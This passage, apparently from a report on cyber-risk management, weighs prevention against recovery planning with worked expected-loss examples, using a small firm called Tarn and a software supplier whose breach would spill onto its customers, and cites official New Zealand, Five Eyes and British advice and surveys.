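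NCSC New Zealand combines the two approaches. Its *Frontier AI* (2026) recommends prioritising flaws in open-source software by how severe the impact would be, how accessible the system is and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw. This is close to estimating expected loss, although a company would also have to consider what each repair costs. The agency's earlier advice for senior leaders, *The implications of Frontier AI models for cyber defence* (2026), suggests that they ask how their organisation protects its critical systems. Official advice therefore treats guarding the crown jewels as one task among several.

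The agencies don't estimate how much loss each action would prevent or what it would cost. Their advice also has to suit both banks and small shops, so it is probably more general than a single company would want. Some evidence does support their emphasis on basic measures. The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for insurers, finds that many incidents still begin with phishing, weak passwords, unpatched software or badly configured systems. Durbin argues instead that most breaches that matter happen because teams haven't agreed on what they are defending. The two explanations can overlap, since a team that doesn't know what systems it has may also fail to patch them, but agreeing on which assets are most valuable would not by itself fix a weak password.

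### Planning to recover

The Five Eyes agencies tell leaders to assume that "breaches will occur". A company can prepare by reducing the damage a breach would do. The Gordon-Loeb model leaves out this option because it assumes that the loss from a breach is fixed.

In the connected example, the database has about a 14% chance of a breach each year, 10% from direct attacks and 4% through the website. Suppose $3 million of the $5 million loss comes from being unable to trade for several weeks and the other $2 million from the theft of records. For $30,000 a year, the company could keep separate backups and practise restoring them, which would cut the cost of the interruption by two-thirds. This would save $2 million per breach, or an average of $280,000 a year. Backups would therefore save slightly more than protecting the database from direct attack, and they work however the attacker gets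 in, even through a zero-day.

Recovery planning saves less as prevention improves. If the company also protected the database and cut the path from the website, the chance of a breach would fall to 5%, and recovery planning would save $100,000 a year, still more than three times its cost. But backups don't help with records that criminals have already copied, and criminals increasingly steal data without locking any files. If the whole $5 million loss came from stolen data, restoring the database quickly would save nothing. A company that mainly fears theft would gain more from keeping fewer records.

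A company can't restore everything at once, so it also has to rank its systems for recovery. The most valuable system may not come first. Suppose Tarn needs its web shop back more than anything else, but the only copy of the password for its backups is on the bookkeeper's locked machine. Tarn would have to recover that machine before it could restore the shop.

A rehearsal can reveal this kind of problem. New Zealand's agency suggests that leaders ask about the results of their last tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through how they would handle an imaginary attack. Tarn's owner could run one in an afternoon by asking what would happen if an attack began on a Wednesday, when the administrator isn't there. Someone would need to know how to take the shop offline, whom to call and where the backups are.

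ICAEW reports that only 25% of British businesses and 19% of charities in the government survey had a formal plan for responding to incidents. Some of the others may have an informal plan that would work, particularly small firms where everyone knows one another. But an informal plan is hard to rehearse, and it may fail if the only person who knows it is away.

### Harm to customers and suppliers

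The Gordon-Loeb model counts only the company's own losses, so a ranking based on it can leave out much of the harm to others.

Suppose a software supplier keeps a support system that lets its staff log in to the computers of 200 customers. If criminals broke into that system, the supplier would lose $20,000 and each customer would lose $100,000. The chance of a break-in is 1% a year, and a $30,000 measure would halve it. On average, the measure would save the supplier $100 a year and its customers $100,000 a year in total. A supplier that considered only its own losses would put the support system near the bottom of its list of assets to protect.

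Lawsuits or lost business could make the supplier bear some of that cost, but customers often can't tell which supplier neglected its security, and few companies check in advance. In the British survey, 15% of businesses reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers and 6% looked further along the supply chain. Compare the Cloud's *UK cyber breaches survey 2026* (2026) points out that businesses still gave these risks little attention even after the attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover.

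Financial regulators have more reason to consider these wider losses, because trouble at one bank can spread to others. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, warned in a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury that AI-driven attacks threaten customers and financial stability as well as the firms themselves. The three bodies tell regulated firms to manage the risks from suppliers and open-source software, consider whether they have appropriate insurance, and be able to recover quickly. They also say firms that have underinvested in basic security will probably become more exposed. But the statement creates no new requirements, and most companies, including Tarn, aren't financial firms.

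Customers could also share the cost. In the support-system example, each would pay $150 a year to prevent an average loss of $500, but they would have to know about the risk and be able to check that the supplier had spent the money on reducing it.
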